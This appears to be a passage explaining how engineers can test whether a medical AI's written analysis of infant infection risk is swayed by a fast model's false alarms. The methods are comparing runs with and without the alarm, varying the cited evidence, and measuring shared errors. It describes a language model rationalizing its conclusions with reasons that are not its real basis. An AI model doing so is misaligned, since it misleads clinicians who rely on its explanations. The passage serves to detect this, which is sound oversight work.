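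Suppose the system flags possible infection in 40 of the infants without the alarm and in 110 with it. The false alarm has changed its conclusion about at least 70 infants, even if every explanation cites real symptoms. Engineers should also run identical records twice, since a language model's answer can vary by chance. If chance variation doesn't account for the difference, the alarm is influencing the analysis, and engineers must keep it out of the notes.

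Engineers can also change the evidence cited in the analysis, such as an unstable temperature. If the conclusion stays the same but the reason given for it changes each time, the analysis is probably a rationalization, unless the remaining evidence is enough to support the conclusion.

Even an analysis that never sees the alarm may repeat its mistakes, because both systems may have learned from the same flawed records. Engineers can check how often the analysis also wrongly suspects infection in infants for whom the fast model raised a false alarm. In the invented figures, it does so in 20 of those 99 infants, or about 20%. If the rate among all healthy infants is only 5%, the two systems share many errors. Some overlap is unavoidable, because certain healthy infants look ill to everyone. The rest may come from the shared data, in which case agreement between the two systems is weaker evidence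 of infection than it seems.
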